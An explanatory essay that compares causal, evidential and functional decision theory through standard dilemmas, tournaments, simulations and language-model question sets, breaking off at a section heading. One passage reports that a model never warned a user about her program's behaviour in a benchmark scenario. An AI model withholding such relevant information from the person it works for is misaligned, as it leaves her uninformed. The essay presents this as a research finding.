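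| Death in Damascus | flees about half the time: −$500 | stays: $0 | stays: $0 |
| Mechanical blackmail | pays: −$1,000 | pays: −$1,000 | refuses: $0 |
| Psychopath Button | presses: about −90 | refrains: 0 | refrains: 0 |
| Bomb | takes Right: −$100 | takes Right: −$100 | takes Left: $0, but burns to death once in 10²⁴ cases |

The amounts are averages over everyone who enters the scenario, including people who never get a letter or see a full box. The predictor is right 99% of the time in both Newcomb cases, and *p* is the probability of termites. The smoking row leaves out the cancer, which the choice doesn't affect, and the Damascus row leaves out death, which nobody escapes. The button row uses Wedgwood's figures.

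### Two reasonable lists with opposite results

Someone who scores by verdicts could test the theories on XOR blackmail, Death in Damascus and the Psychopath Button. The usual verdicts are that the agent should refuse to pay, stay where she is and leave the button alone. FDT gives all three verdicts, EDT two and simple CDT one. Philosophers have argued about Newcomb's problem for decades without settling it, so there is good reason to use cases on which intuitions are less divided, as Soares and Levinstein try to do.

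Someone else could choose Newcomb's problem, the transparent version and Bomb. This list has the most famous case and two in which the agent can see what each option will bring, so nobody can attribute the result to a dispute about probabilities. According to *Tournament Decision Theory*, most decision theorists now favour taking both boxes in the original problem. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that taking both is also the most common view in the transparent version. MacAskill finds FDT's advice in Bomb more implausible than the worst advice of CDT or EDT. On these verdicts CDT scores three, EDT two and FDT zero, the reverse of the first ranking.

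Rewording a case can change the ranking just as replacing it can. In a story from Derek Parfit, a driver who can detect lies with 99% accuracy finds an agent dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. CDT and EDT agents know they would see no reason to pay once in the city, so they can't honestly promise the money, and they die in the desert. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this is the transparent Newcomb problem with a rescue in place of the million. Yet many people would pay the driver and also take both boxes in the Newcomb version, so FDT gains or loses a point depending on which version is on the list.

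The same example complicates the case against FDT in Bomb. MacAskill appeals to a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who knows exactly what each option will bring should take the one with the highest utility. Defenders of FDT answer that the hitchhiker also violates the principle when she pays, because she is already safe and knows it. Anyone who thinks she should pay can't use the principle against FDT without qualifying it.

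Listing both wordings would count one disagreement twice. Ahmed (2010) makes a similar complaint about Egan's cases in *Smokers and psychos*. He argues that they refute CDT only if Newcomb's problem already does, and that they add nothing to the argument against it. If he is right, a list with five such cases contains much less evidence than it seems to.

With payoff scoring, the choice of cases can still reverse the order of EDT and CDT. EDT comes out ahead on Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus, and CDT on the smoking lesion and XOR blackmail. FDT never comes last on the averages in the table, unless death in Bomb is worse than losing about $10²⁶. But the cases in the table aren't a random sample, since both blackmail cases come from a 2015 paper by Soares and Benja Fallenstein, written before Soares and Yudkowsky published FDT.

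Other authors have written cases in which FDT does badly. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* describes an agent deciding whether to have children. Parenthood would make her miserable, but she would rather exist and be miserable than not exist. She believes that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended childlessness, he would probably not have had her, so FDT recommends having children. A CDT agent with the same father also exists because he followed FDT, but she stays childless and happy.

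### Counting everyone, or only those who get the letter

The averages in the table also depend on which agents we count. In XOR blackmail, all agents with termites lose $1,000,000, whether they would pay or refuse. Without termites, agents who would pay get the letter and lose $1,000, while agents who would refuse lose nothing. Payers therefore lose $1,000(1 − *p*) more on average. But if we count only agents who receive the letter, payers lose $1,000 because none of them have termites, and refusers lose $1,000,000 because all of them do.

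The transparent Newcomb problem shows a similar reversal. An agent who would leave the $1,000 when both boxes are full finds the million 99% of the time. Otherwise she takes the $1,000 beside an empty box, so she averages $990,010. An agent who would take both finds the million only when the predictor errs, and averages $11,000. But among agents who see two full boxes, the one who takes both is $1,000 richer.

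| | Average over everyone | Average over those who get the letter or see the million |
|---|---|---|
| XOR blackmail: pay | −$1,000,000*p* − $1,000(1 − *p*) | −$1,000 |
| XOR blackmail: refuse | −$1,000,000*p* | −$1,000,000 |
| Transparent Newcomb: leave the $1,000 | $990,010 | $1,000,000 |
| Transparent Newcomb: take both | $11,000 | $1,001,000 |

Schwarz uses this kind of reversal against FDT. An agent who is already being blackmailed, or who can already see the million, does better if she follows CDT. He accepts that one can also count the blackmail FDT agents avoid because blackmailers know they won't pay. An engineer designing an agent for a whole lifetime would want to count it, but Schwarz doubts that this makes FDT's advice rational for someone who is being blackmailed now.

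In XOR blackmail, though, a causal theorist can't just compare how people who get the letter fare, because that would favour paying. She has to add that the payers and refusers who get the letter live in different houses, whereas everyone who sees the million has the same boxes in front of her. For any given house, paying costs $1,000 with or without termites. Across these two cases, FDT never loses if we average over everyone, EDT never loses if we compare agents with the same evidence, and CDT never loses if we compare agents in the same circumstances.

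### Repairs and further counterexamples

The theories have changed in response to such cases. Simple CDT evaluates acts using the agent's initial probabilities. Suppose the agent in Damascus is 90% sure she will stay. Staying then looks worth $100,000 and fleeing $899,000, so she should flee, but if she had started out expecting to flee, she should have stayed. One repair requires an option to be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best once the agent supposes she has chosen it. Neither staying nor fleeing is ratifiable, so this version of CDT forbids both. A more permissive version allows every option when none is ratifiable, but then it also allows pressing the button.

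Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce proposed a subtler repair, deliberational CDT. The agent treats her own evaluation as evidence about what she will do. If fleeing looks better, she becomes more confident that she will flee, and therefore that Death will be in Aleppo. She re-evaluates the options until she has no reason to change her probabilities. In Damascus, she ends up 50.05% confident that she will stay. Joyce would then permit either act. Soares and Levinstein assume that she decides by a mental coin toss with those odds, which produces the table's loss of about $500. In the Psychopath Button, she ends up fairly sure that she won't press.

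Arif Ahmed then gave the agent a third option. For $1, she can buy a coin whose flip Death can't predict and use it to choose the city, which gives her an even chance of survival. Soares and Levinstein work through the case assuming her life is worth $1,000 and travel is free. Buying the coin is then worth $499, but whatever she believes about Death's location, at least one city is worth $500 or more under CDT. Deliberational CDT therefore recommends not buying the coin, which leads to certain death.

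They add a case that also defeats other standard versions of CDT. The agent can pay to climb Mount Olympus, where a conversation with the gods would make dying worth $500 to her on balance. Dying in either city is worth nothing. Death will be wherever she goes, so EDT and FDT recommend the climb. No standard version of CDT does, because wherever Death is, she would do better in either city than on Olympus.

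In *Decision problems without equilibria*, Schwarz argues against the idea that an agent should settle into indecision. Suppose Death always catches people who are undecided, but catches people who make a firm choice only 60% of the time. The agent should surely make a firm choice, yet choosing either city is unratifiable. In another case, the agent's only ratifiable option is to go to a city where a god will torture her, although she could have a mildly unpleasant evening elsewhere. Schwarz defends CDT, but admits that he isn't sure what to say about such cases.

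Wedgwood's Benchmark Theory had a similar history. It gives the right answer about the button, but three options cause trouble. The table below, from *Tournament Decision Theory*, adds Babylon to a version of Death in Damascus in which the agent would rather die in Aleppo:

| | Death predicts Aleppo | Death predicts Damascus | Death predicts Babylon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 100 | 1,100 | −1 |
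| Go to Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | −1 |
| Go to Babylon | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Benchmark Theory compares each option with the average of its column, assuming that Death predicted correctly. Aleppo falls short of its average by about 266 and Damascus by about 366, while Babylon matches its average. The theory therefore requires the agent to choose Babylon, which is never better than the other cities and usually much worse. Wedgwood's remedy was to exclude options that don't deserve to be taken seriously, such as dominated ones. Rachael Briggs replied that this remedy fails if the payoffs change slightly. If the −1 in the bottom right corner becomes −0.99999999999, Babylon is no longer dominated, and the theory requires it again.

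EDT has its own repairs. The tickle defence lets EDT agents smoke in the smoking lesion case, but it doesn't work in XOR blackmail, where an EDT agent pays the blackmailer even if she knows her own desires perfectly. This is partly why Soares and Levinstein prefer XOR blackmail to the smoking lesion as a test case. *Egan and Agents* proposes a revised EDT that replaces the agent's conditional probabilities with fictitious equal ones in cases where the ordinary theory would mislead her.

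UDT and FDT differ from TDT in how an agent should use her observations. If a TDT agent accepts that the million is in front of her before asking which output is best, she can still conclude that she should take both boxes. A UDT agent avoids this by following the policy that looked best before she saw the boxes. Soares and Levinstein describe FDT as a generalisation of UDT and a successor to TDT.

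### What a repaired theory's record is worth

A correct answer is evidence for a theory only if the theory might have given a wrong one. If philosophers adjust a theory until it recommends leaving the button alone, it will pass that test whether or not it is true. In the extreme case, a list of the eight cases in the table with the preferred answer beside each would get a perfect score, but it would give no answer for a ninth case. Statisticians avoid this problem by testing a model on data they didn't use to build it. The equivalent here would be to credit a theory only for cases that appeared after it took its present form. Deliberational CDT, which dates from 2008 to 2012, would then be tested on Ahmed's coin, published in 2014, and FDT would be tested on Bomb.

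Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT handles all their cases without ad hoc changes, and its formula does stay the same, but someone has to draw a new map of dependencies for each case. Soares and Levinstein acknowledge several ways to model the Psychopath Button for FDT and choose the one they find most natural. MacAskill imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. This predictor runs nothing like the agent's procedure, so the natural reading of FDT recommends taking both boxes, but a defender could draw the map differently to get the other answer. Until there are rules for drawing the map, defenders of FDT can accommodate an awkward case without visibly changing the theory.

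Still, it would be strange to fault a theory because its defenders learned from their mistakes. Death in Damascus exposed a gap in simple CDT, but the reason for the repair doesn't depend on that case. An agent shouldn't act before she has used all her evidence, including her own evaluation of her options. Schwarz denies that ratifiability is a repair at all. He knows of nobody who ever defended the simple version and suggests calling it "strawman CDT", though a commenter on his post names a philosopher who defends something close to it.

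A repair is more credible if it also solves problems that its author wasn't trying to fix. *Tournament Decision Theory* aims for this. Its theory compares options two at a time by how much the agent would regret each choice, then picks a winner as a sports league might. This gives the intuitive answer in all eight cases the paper considers, but the paper warns that "it might be that we simply haven't chosen the right examples". So it also argues from the structure of the theory that some kinds of serious counterexample can't arise. It suggests that the same method could help in ethics, where a parent who judges an adoption by what is best for her own child faces a similar difficulty, since her choice determines which child is hers.

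### Why no theory can fit every intuition

Briggs argues in *Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes* (2010) that this run of counterexamples is no accident. Imagine the agent as she would be just after choosing each of her options. Each of these future selves knows what she chose, has updated her beliefs about the predictor, and rates every option by its causal expected utility. A decision theory has to combine their ratings into one ranking, much as an election combines votes. Two conditions seem reasonable:

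- Pareto: if at least one future self rates A above B, and none rates B above A, then the theory ranks A above B.
- Self-sovereignty: the ranking of A against B depends only on the ratings of the self who chose A and the self who chose B.

Briggs proved that no theory can always satisfy both. A small example with three options shows why:

| Rating of | Self who chose A | Self who chose B | Self who chose C |
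|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The selves who chose A and B both rate B above A. By self-sovereignty, the third self's rating can't affect this comparison, so the theory must rank the two options as it would if she agreed with the others. In that case all three would rate B above A, and Pareto would require the theory to rank B above A too. By the same reasoning, C must rank above B, and A above C. These rankings form a cycle, so the theory can't put the three options in order.

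Every theory therefore has to break at least one of the conditions. EDT uses only each self's rating of the option she chose, so it satisfies self-sovereignty, but it breaks Pareto in Newcomb's problem, where both selves rate two-boxing $1,000 higher. Benchmark Theory breaks Pareto when it sends the agent to Babylon. Simple CDT averages the ratings of all the selves, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each choice is. This respects Pareto as long as she gives every choice some probability, but it lets the third self affect the comparison between the other two. FDT recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, so it also breaks Pareto. Its defenders would reply that the future selves shouldn't be using causal expected utility.

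Recording how strongly each self prefers an option doesn't remove the problem, because the argument above already lets a theory use the sizes of the ratings. One reader had suggested that it might, as it does for some voting paradoxes, in an online discussion, *‘Decision-theoretic paradoxes as voting paradoxes’*. Another reader correctly objected that the result can't distinguish CDT from "evil-CDT", which always picks the worst option. This limits what the theorem shows. No theory can satisfy every intuition if those intuitions include both conditions, so one counterexample isn't enough to reject a theory. But some theories may break the conditions far more often, or with worse results, than others. Briggs also argues that in most decisions the future selves all agree, and then every plausible theory recommends the same option.

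### The worry about hand-picked dilemmas

Yudkowsky and Soares consider an objection of this kind to their own paper. FDT agents act as though they could control mathematical functions and events in the past. A critic might call this a delusion and say the paper's "hand-picked dilemmas" happen to reward it. FDT's success in them would then be a poor guide to how it does elsewhere, and the critic might expect it to fail some fair test that nobody has thought of yet.

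They answer that FDT agents are no more deluded than CDT agents. In a deterministic world, a CDT agent can physically perform only one act, yet she chooses by imagining herself performing others. An FDT agent likewise imagines her procedure giving outputs that it can't give, so if imagining the impossible is a fault, both theories have it. This is a fair reply to the charge of delusion, but it doesn't show that the dilemmas are representative. A list of cases could still favour one theory even if both ways of imagining alternatives are equally respectable.

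Yudkowsky and Soares's only evidence on that question is that they haven't managed to construct an intuitively fair dilemma in which FDT loses to a rival. People who have just designed a theory are not the most likely to find its weak points, and Schwarz, who did not design FDT, tells a story about parenthood that may be such a dilemma. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that no theory can do best in every setting. They call their case for FDT informal and say they would prefer a general-purpose way of comparing decision theories.

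## What have simulations, tournaments and question sets shown?

Some researchers have tried to avoid relying on hand-picked dilemmas by writing decision rules as programs and running them. A program's score doesn't depend on anyone's intuitions, but someone still has to choose the game, the opponents and the scoring method, and in most of these studies those choices strongly influence the result.

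### Axelrod's tournaments

The best-known contest of this kind uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the version the political scientist Robert Axelrod used, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Defecting earns a player more whatever the other does, yet two defectors do worse than two cooperators. When the same pair play many rounds, each can reward or punish the other's earlier moves.

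In 1979 Axelrod invited 14 scientists who had studied the Prisoner's Dilemma to submit programs that would play it. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program, against a copy of itself and against a program that moved at random. Tit for Tat, the simplest entry, scored the most points overall. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It averaged 504 points a match, where each player would have earned 600 if both always cooperated and 200 if both always defected. Axelrod told entrants these results and held a second tournament with 63 programs. The length of each match was random, so nobody could plan for the last round. Tit for Tat won again. Axelrod concluded that it succeeded because it was "nice" (never the first to defect), quick to retaliate, forgiving and easy to understand.

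In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) applied different rules to the scores from the first tournament. Tit for Tat can never outscore its opponent in a match, because it defects only after the opponent has done so. It therefore comes last if we count matches won, as in chess tournaments. The program that beat the most opponents (twelve) had finished in the bottom five on points. Across all 15 programs, the two rankings were almost uncorrelated (−0.10).

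They also changed the format. They split the programs into three groups of five and sent the winner of each group to a final, as many sports do, and they worked through all 756,756 ways of making the split:

| Program | Place in 1979 | Average points in 1979 | Matches won | Share of two-stage tournaments won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 1st | 504 | 0 | 11.0% |
| "T&C" | 2nd | 500 | 11 | 30.0% |
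| "S&R" | 6th | 478 | 10 | 24.8% |

Tit for Tat reached the final more often than any other program but usually lost there. The eight nice programs all earn about 600 points from one another, so their 1979 ranking depended mainly on their scores against two weaker programs, which Axelrod called kingmakers. Tit for Tat got 597 points against each kingmaker, while the third-place program got only 158 against one of them. The kingmakers seldom survive the group stage, and without them Tit for Tat loses its advantage. In a tournament of only the eight nice programs, it tied for last place.

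Tit for Tat did no better in a larger tournament of 176 strategies, described in the 2017 paper *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. The researchers repeated the tournament 50,000 times, because 53 of the strategies move partly at random, and Tit for Tat never won.

All these contests rank strategies for the prisoner's dilemma, not decision theories. A strategy specifies what to do after each sequence of moves in that game, so it doesn't apply to Newcomb's problem or the smoking lesion. Followers of CDT, EDT and FDT who held the same beliefs about the other entries could all have submitted Tit for Tat. Even the match against a copy needn't lead them to submit different programs, since submitting a program causes both copies to play as they do. The tournaments are relevant here because they show how much a ranking can depend on which strategies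 are entered and on the format, even when every score is correct.

### Functional decision theory in an evolving population

Comparing the theories themselves requires building agents that follow them. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) simulates populations of FDT and CDT agents in which high earners reproduce and low earners die off. It leaves out EDT, citing that theory's problems and unpopularity.

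The first game was a single-round prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 7 points if both cooperated and 4 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator got 1. Each of the 10,000 agents either followed FDT, always cooperated or always defected. The defectors represented CDT, which always recommends defecting in a single round. Before choosing, each agent received a signal of its opponent's type that was right 90% of the time. In each generation, 1% of the agents reproduced, 1% died and 0.1% changed type at random.

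An FDT agent who gets the signal "FDT" reasons that another FDT agent with the same signal will make the same choice, so she cooperates. On any other signal she defects. When the three types were equally common, FDT agents averaged 6.8 points, defectors 6.1 and cooperators 3.1, and FDT took over the population. When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, FDT agents always defected and did no better than CDT. An accuracy of about 65% was enough for them to win eventually. They also won when defectors started as about nine-tenths of the population, but only if some agents changed type at random. Otherwise the proportions barely changed.

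Topper included no agent that could fake the signal by looking like FDT and then defecting. Such an agent would have exploited the FDT agents' cooperation. Topper also left out EDT agents, which would probably have cooperated too, since an EDT agent treats her own choice as evidence about what similar agents with the same signal will do. The result therefore counts against CDT in this environment but doesn't show whether FDT is better than EDT.

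Topper's second game was the transparent Newcomb problem, with rewards of 10,000 and 1,000 and a predictor that was right 99% of the time. FDT agents average 9,910 and CDT agents 1,100, so FDT spread quickly, even from a population that began with no FDT agents. When Topper drew the rewards and the predictor's accuracy at random, FDT soon dominated in three of the first six runs.

The ranking in this game depends on which agents we count. Topper's agents reproduce according to everything they earn over 100 rounds, including the rounds in which they find an empty box. If only agents facing two full boxes reproduced, CDT would spread instead. Topper hoped that the program would settle the matter empirically instead of by philosophical argument, but running it can't show which count is right, because Topper had to choose one to write it.

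In the third game, agents guess a number from 0 to 100 and try to hit two-thirds of the average guess. A third of the population guessed at random, a third followed CDT and a third followed FDT. In the first round, FDT agents guessed 21.05, which was exactly right, and CDT agents guessed 23.68. They differed because Topper programmed the CDT agents to forecast the average guess as if no other CDT agents were playing. Topper concedes that this is "rather shallow". An agent can follow CDT and still forecast what other CDT agents will do. If the CDT agents forecast everyone correctly, both groups would guess 20 and tie.

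### What trial and error leads to

Unlike Topper's agents, which had their decision theories built in, reinforcement learners start without one and adjust their choices according to the rewards they get. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) worked out how such learners end up behaving when rewards depend on their policy (the probability with which they choose each act) as well as on the act itself. In one of their examples, careful driving by a self-driving car prevents accidents on any given day, but other drivers start cutting in front of these cars once they know the cars are always careful.

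The learners they studied keep an estimate of the average reward from each act. They mostly choose the act with the highest estimate, and sometimes try another. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the small prize is 5, the large one is 10, and the predictor forecasts one-boxing with the same probability *p* with which the learner one-boxes. The averages are then:

- One-boxing: 10*p*
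- Two-boxing: 10*p* + 5
- The whole policy: 5 + 5*p*

The best policy is to one-box every time, which earns 10. But a learner who nearly always one-boxes will occasionally try two-boxing, and will usually get 15 when she does. Her estimate for two-boxing rises, so she does it more often. The predictor then forecasts it more often, and the average payoff from each choice falls. Two-boxing still earns 5 more on average than one-boxing, so she keeps shifting towards it until she always two-boxes and gets 5 each time.

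Bell and colleagues prove a general result that explains this. If the learner's estimates become accurate and she ends up choosing only the acts with the highest estimates, then any policy she settles on must be ratifiable, meaning that, given that policy, no act would earn more than the ones she chooses. Some causal theorists require much the same of options. In Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing is ratifiable.

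Learners do not always settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, choosing each city half the time is both the best policy and the only ratifiable one, but some common learners never mix their choices evenly, so they keep switching. Bell and colleagues constructed a "Repellor Problem" with three acts, where the only ratifiable policy is to choose each act a third of the time. Learners that get close to that policy tend to move away from it.

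The same sort of learner can end up taking one box or two in Newcomb's problem, depending on whether the predictor responds to her act or to her policy, so the Newcomb result shouldn't be counted as a point for CDT or as a fact about learners in the problem generally. Bell and colleagues note that in most versions the predictor forecasts the act itself with a fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise in a way that the predictor fails to foresee. The problem is then an ordinary learning task, and if the predictor is accurate, a learner finds that one-boxing pays far more on average and learns to one-box. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), basic learners in Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma settled on the act with the highest expected utility. The paper left techniques from causal decision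 theory for later work.

### Learners that plan for the worst

Bayesian learners assign a probability to every hypothesis they consider, and can go badly wrong if none is true. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory designed for that situation. When an agent has no basis for assigning probabilities to some possibilities, it picks the policy whose worst case among them is best. In May 2026, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built a small working version, described in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, and tested it in several environments. Most were "bandits", in which a learner repeatedly pulls one of two levers that pay out with unknown probabilities.

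In four standard bandit problems, Aryal and colleagues gave the infra-Bayesian learner the same probabilities as a Bayesian one, and the two behaved identically, as expected. In another, an unknown process reset the payout probabilities at every step, keeping the first lever's between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second's between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian learner always pulled the second lever because its lowest possible payout probability was higher. Each of the Bayesian learners in the comparison was certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, so some of them pulled the first. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian learner that spread its probability evenly would also have pulled the second lever, so the infra-Bayesian learner's advantage depended on which Bayesian learners it was compared with.

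The most informative test used a trap. One lever pays out 70% of the time and the other 30%. In "risky" worlds, pulling the better lever also carries some chance of losing 1,000, while in "safe" worlds it doesn't. The Bayesian learners started with an estimate of how likely a risky world was, while the infra-Bayesian learner planned for the worse of the two kinds of world. In the results below, the Bayesian learners always pulled the lever with the highest estimated value, and regret is how far a learner's expected earnings fell short of those of someone who knew the true world.

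| Risky worlds | Learner | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expected 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expected 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian who expected 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Caution let the infra-Bayesian learner avoid a disaster in the comparison with a badly misinformed Bayesian learner, gave it no advantage over a well-informed one, and made it perform much worse when most worlds were safe. Which learner looks best therefore depends on how many risky worlds the experimenter includes and what beliefs about them the Bayesian learner is given.

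Aryal and colleagues also report success in Newcomb's problem. With prizes of 1 and 10, their agent one-boxed whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeded 55%, which is the best policy. But they gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and no unknown worst case to guard against. They ran no CDT or EDT agents for comparison. They discuss those theories only in the text, where they acknowledge that EDT also one-boxes, though they think for the wrong reason. The experiment shows that the program can compute the best policy from a full description of the problem, but it provides no evidence that infra-Bayesian agents do better than EDT agents.

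### Questions with an answer key, and questions without one

In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues introduced a set of multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems for language models, the programs behind chatbots. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the current version, DTBench, contains 537 questions. Of these, 407 are capability questions, such as what CDT would recommend in a given scenario. A second expert checked each answer, and random guessing would score 40%. The other 130 are attitude questions, such as whether the agent in Newcomb's problem should take one box. These have no agreed answers, so they don't count towards a model's score.

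This division limits what any answer key can show. Supporters of CDT and EDT can use the same key for the capability questions, because they agree about what each theory recommends. A model that gets them all right has shown that it can apply both theories, but it could accept either one. To mark the attitude questions, someone would first have to decide which theory was correct, and the scores would only repeat that decision. Verdict scoring has the same weakness when philosophers disagree about the verdicts.

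Models have little room left to improve on the capability questions. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, reported in August that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of them correctly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 confirms an earlier finding that models with higher capability scores agree more often with EDT on the attitude questions. The same model also tends to agree more with EDT when it has longer to reason.

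The questions barely distinguish EDT from FDT, so even if the best reasoners are treated as experts, this result gives little support to EDT over FDT. In comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of an earlier Anthropic model, one of the people behind the set explains that the two theories nearly always agree on it. The set includes a few cases like XOR blackmail, where they disagree, and very few like the smoking lesion, because defenders of EDT deny that their theory forbids smoking in realistic versions.

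Anthropic therefore read through Mythos 5's reasoning and found 102 answers in which the model had worked out what FDT or a close relative would recommend. In 90 of them it concluded that FDT and EDT gave the same answer, and it always chose that answer. In the other 12 it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT rather than EDT, and it followed FDT in 10. So the trend may really be towards FDT, although no expert checked the model's judgements about what FDT recommends. In one of the 12 cases, a version of XOR blackmail, the model named the Yudkowsky and Soares paper that the problem came from and noted that the "expected answer" was to refuse, so an answer like that may show only that the model has read the literature.

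Some of the questions also measure things other than views about decision theory. In one, an AI assistant notices that a program its user has written will produce an agent that behaves more like CDT than EDT, and the model has to say whether the assistant must warn her. Claude Opus 4.7 said no every time, which counts as the CDT answer, although someone could say no without having any view about decision theory. Emery Cooper, who helped make the set, reviewed the questions on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT. Sixteen were confounded like this one, and only 2 of the other 17 were cases where FDT departs from ordinary EDT because it chooses a policy in advance.

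A model's attitudes can also change with training that involves no philosophical argument. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* describes an experiment in which the model Kimi K2.6 was trained on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. The training graded each attempt by the points it would average against the other attempts in its group, and reinforced those that beat the group's average. Whenever a group contained both cooperators and defectors, the defectors scored higher, even though a group of cooperators would have earned more, so Kimi learned to defect. It also became 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory, and 24 of its answers to the attitude questions switched from EDT to CDT, while only 2 switched the other way. Bell and colleagues' learners move towards two-boxing for a similar reason, since both kinds of training reward an act for doing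 well against the current behaviour of others. Kimi's shift shouldn't count as evidence for CDT. For much the same reason, the trend towards EDT among models without this extra training is only weak evidence for EDT, since we don't know what in their training produced it.

Models' choices in actual games are no easier to interpret. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar the other player was to them, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and then had them play a single-round prisoner's dilemma. A CDT agent would ignore the figure, while an EDT agent would cooperate if it was high enough. Six models never cooperated at 0%, reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80%, in 7 trials out of 10, and then less and less as similarity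 rose further. Three of the models also cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, and some cooperated less when the same information was given as a measure of difference. A model can therefore cooperate as EDT recommends without consistently following EDT.

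## How can a scenario be built to defeat any given theory?

An experimenter who picks the game and the entrants can strongly influence who wins. Someone who writes the scenario from scratch can make the followers of almost any decision theory earn less than other people do. Some of these scenarios are too crude to prove anything, but others look a lot like Newcomb's problem.

### Paying people for the theory they follow

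The crudest way is to make the payoff depend on which theory the agent uses. *How can we compare decision theories?*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives an example with two envelopes. The right one always holds $1,000. The left one holds $1 billion, but only if the agent isn't using theory A to choose between them, so followers of A can get at most $1,000. A commenter on *Identity and quining in UDT*, a post by the researcher Vanessa Kosoy, imagines a harsher case, in which a proton beam destroys any computer as soon as it starts to run a certain decision procedure.

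Almost everyone dismisses such cases. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that anyone can write them against FDT as easily as against CDT, but reply that the cases hardly show which theory is better for making decisions. A follower of A would not have become a billionaire whichever envelope she took. The payoff depends on who is choosing, so it doesn't show how well she chooses. Sjölander excludes these cases from his theorems by assuming that a theory affects an agent's utility only through her act. He gives a milder example of a violation, in which CDT might make people so introspective that they become unhappy, even if the acts it recommends are good for them.

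A slightly less crude method pays people for what they would do in some other scenario. Suppose that followers of A and B choose differently in Newcomb's problem. The predictor simulates the agent in Newcomb's problem and puts $1,000,000 in the left envelope only if she chose as B recommends. The rules don't refer to any theory, but commenters on the post recognised that the game still favours B's followers, since the simulated agent knew nothing about the envelopes when she chose her boxes. One commenter compared it to a predictor who asks whether you prefer red or blue and pays a million dollars if you happen to share its preference.

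Yudkowsky and Soares give a sharper example. An agent can take either $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will hit her brain and reverse her choice, in which case she will need a $1,000 check-up. An EDT agent who believes she nearly always takes the $1 treats taking the $100 as evidence of a cosmic ray, so she keeps taking the $1. A CDT agent takes the $100. EDT agents would do better than CDT agents in a different game that punished everyone who would take the $100 in this one, but that should not count in EDT's favour.

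A scenario is therefore a serious problem for a theory only if the payoff depends on nothing but what the agent does in that scenario.

### Simulating the theory instead of the agent

In 2012 the LessWrong contributor drnickbone published two scenarios that meet this condition, both aimed at TDT. One is a variation on Newcomb's problem. The small box holds $1,000 as usual. Before the agent arrives, the predictor simulates a TDT agent facing this same problem, and it never examines the real agent. It puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the simulated agent took only that box, and leaves it empty otherwise.

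A TDT agent regards herself and the simulated agent as two runs of the same computation. If she takes both boxes, so did the simulated agent, and she will find only $1,000. She therefore takes one box and gets $1,000,000. A CDT or EDT agent can work out that the simulated TDT agent took one box and that the million must be there, so she takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. The gap grows with the small prize, because a TDT agent takes one box as long as that prize is below $1,000,000. If it is $999,000, she gets $1,000,000 while a CDT or EDT agent gets $1,999,000.

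The scenario doesn't have to single out TDT. In a variant from the discussion that followed, the predictor tosses a fair coin to decide whether to simulate a TDT agent or a CDT agent. TDT agents still take one box, because if they took both, neither simulation would lead to a full box. They average $500,000, while CDT agents take both boxes and average $501,000.

Kosoy later arrived at the same design with UDT in TDT's place and called it the anti-Newcomb problem. She attributes UDT's failure to the agent counting anything that runs its source code as itself, including the predictor's simulation. Kosoy would instead have the agent ask which agent its designer should have built. The predictor simulates UDT whatever the designer builds, so the million is there regardless, and the designer should build an agent that takes both boxes.

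This design doesn't defeat every theory, however. Let XDT stand for whichever theory the predictor simulates:

| What the simulated XDT agent does | XDT's followers get | Everyone else can get |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 |

If XDT recommends taking both boxes, the opaque box is empty and the most anyone can make is $1,000, so nobody earns more than XDT's followers. Kosoy thinks the correct theory would recommend this. A commenter objected that XDT's followers could have had a million dollars if XDT had recommended one box. Kosoy answered that no other agent would do better in that scenario. Both are right about the figures. A theory can ensure that nobody outearns its followers here, but each follower then gets $999,000 less than they could have.

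### Ten boxes and one prize

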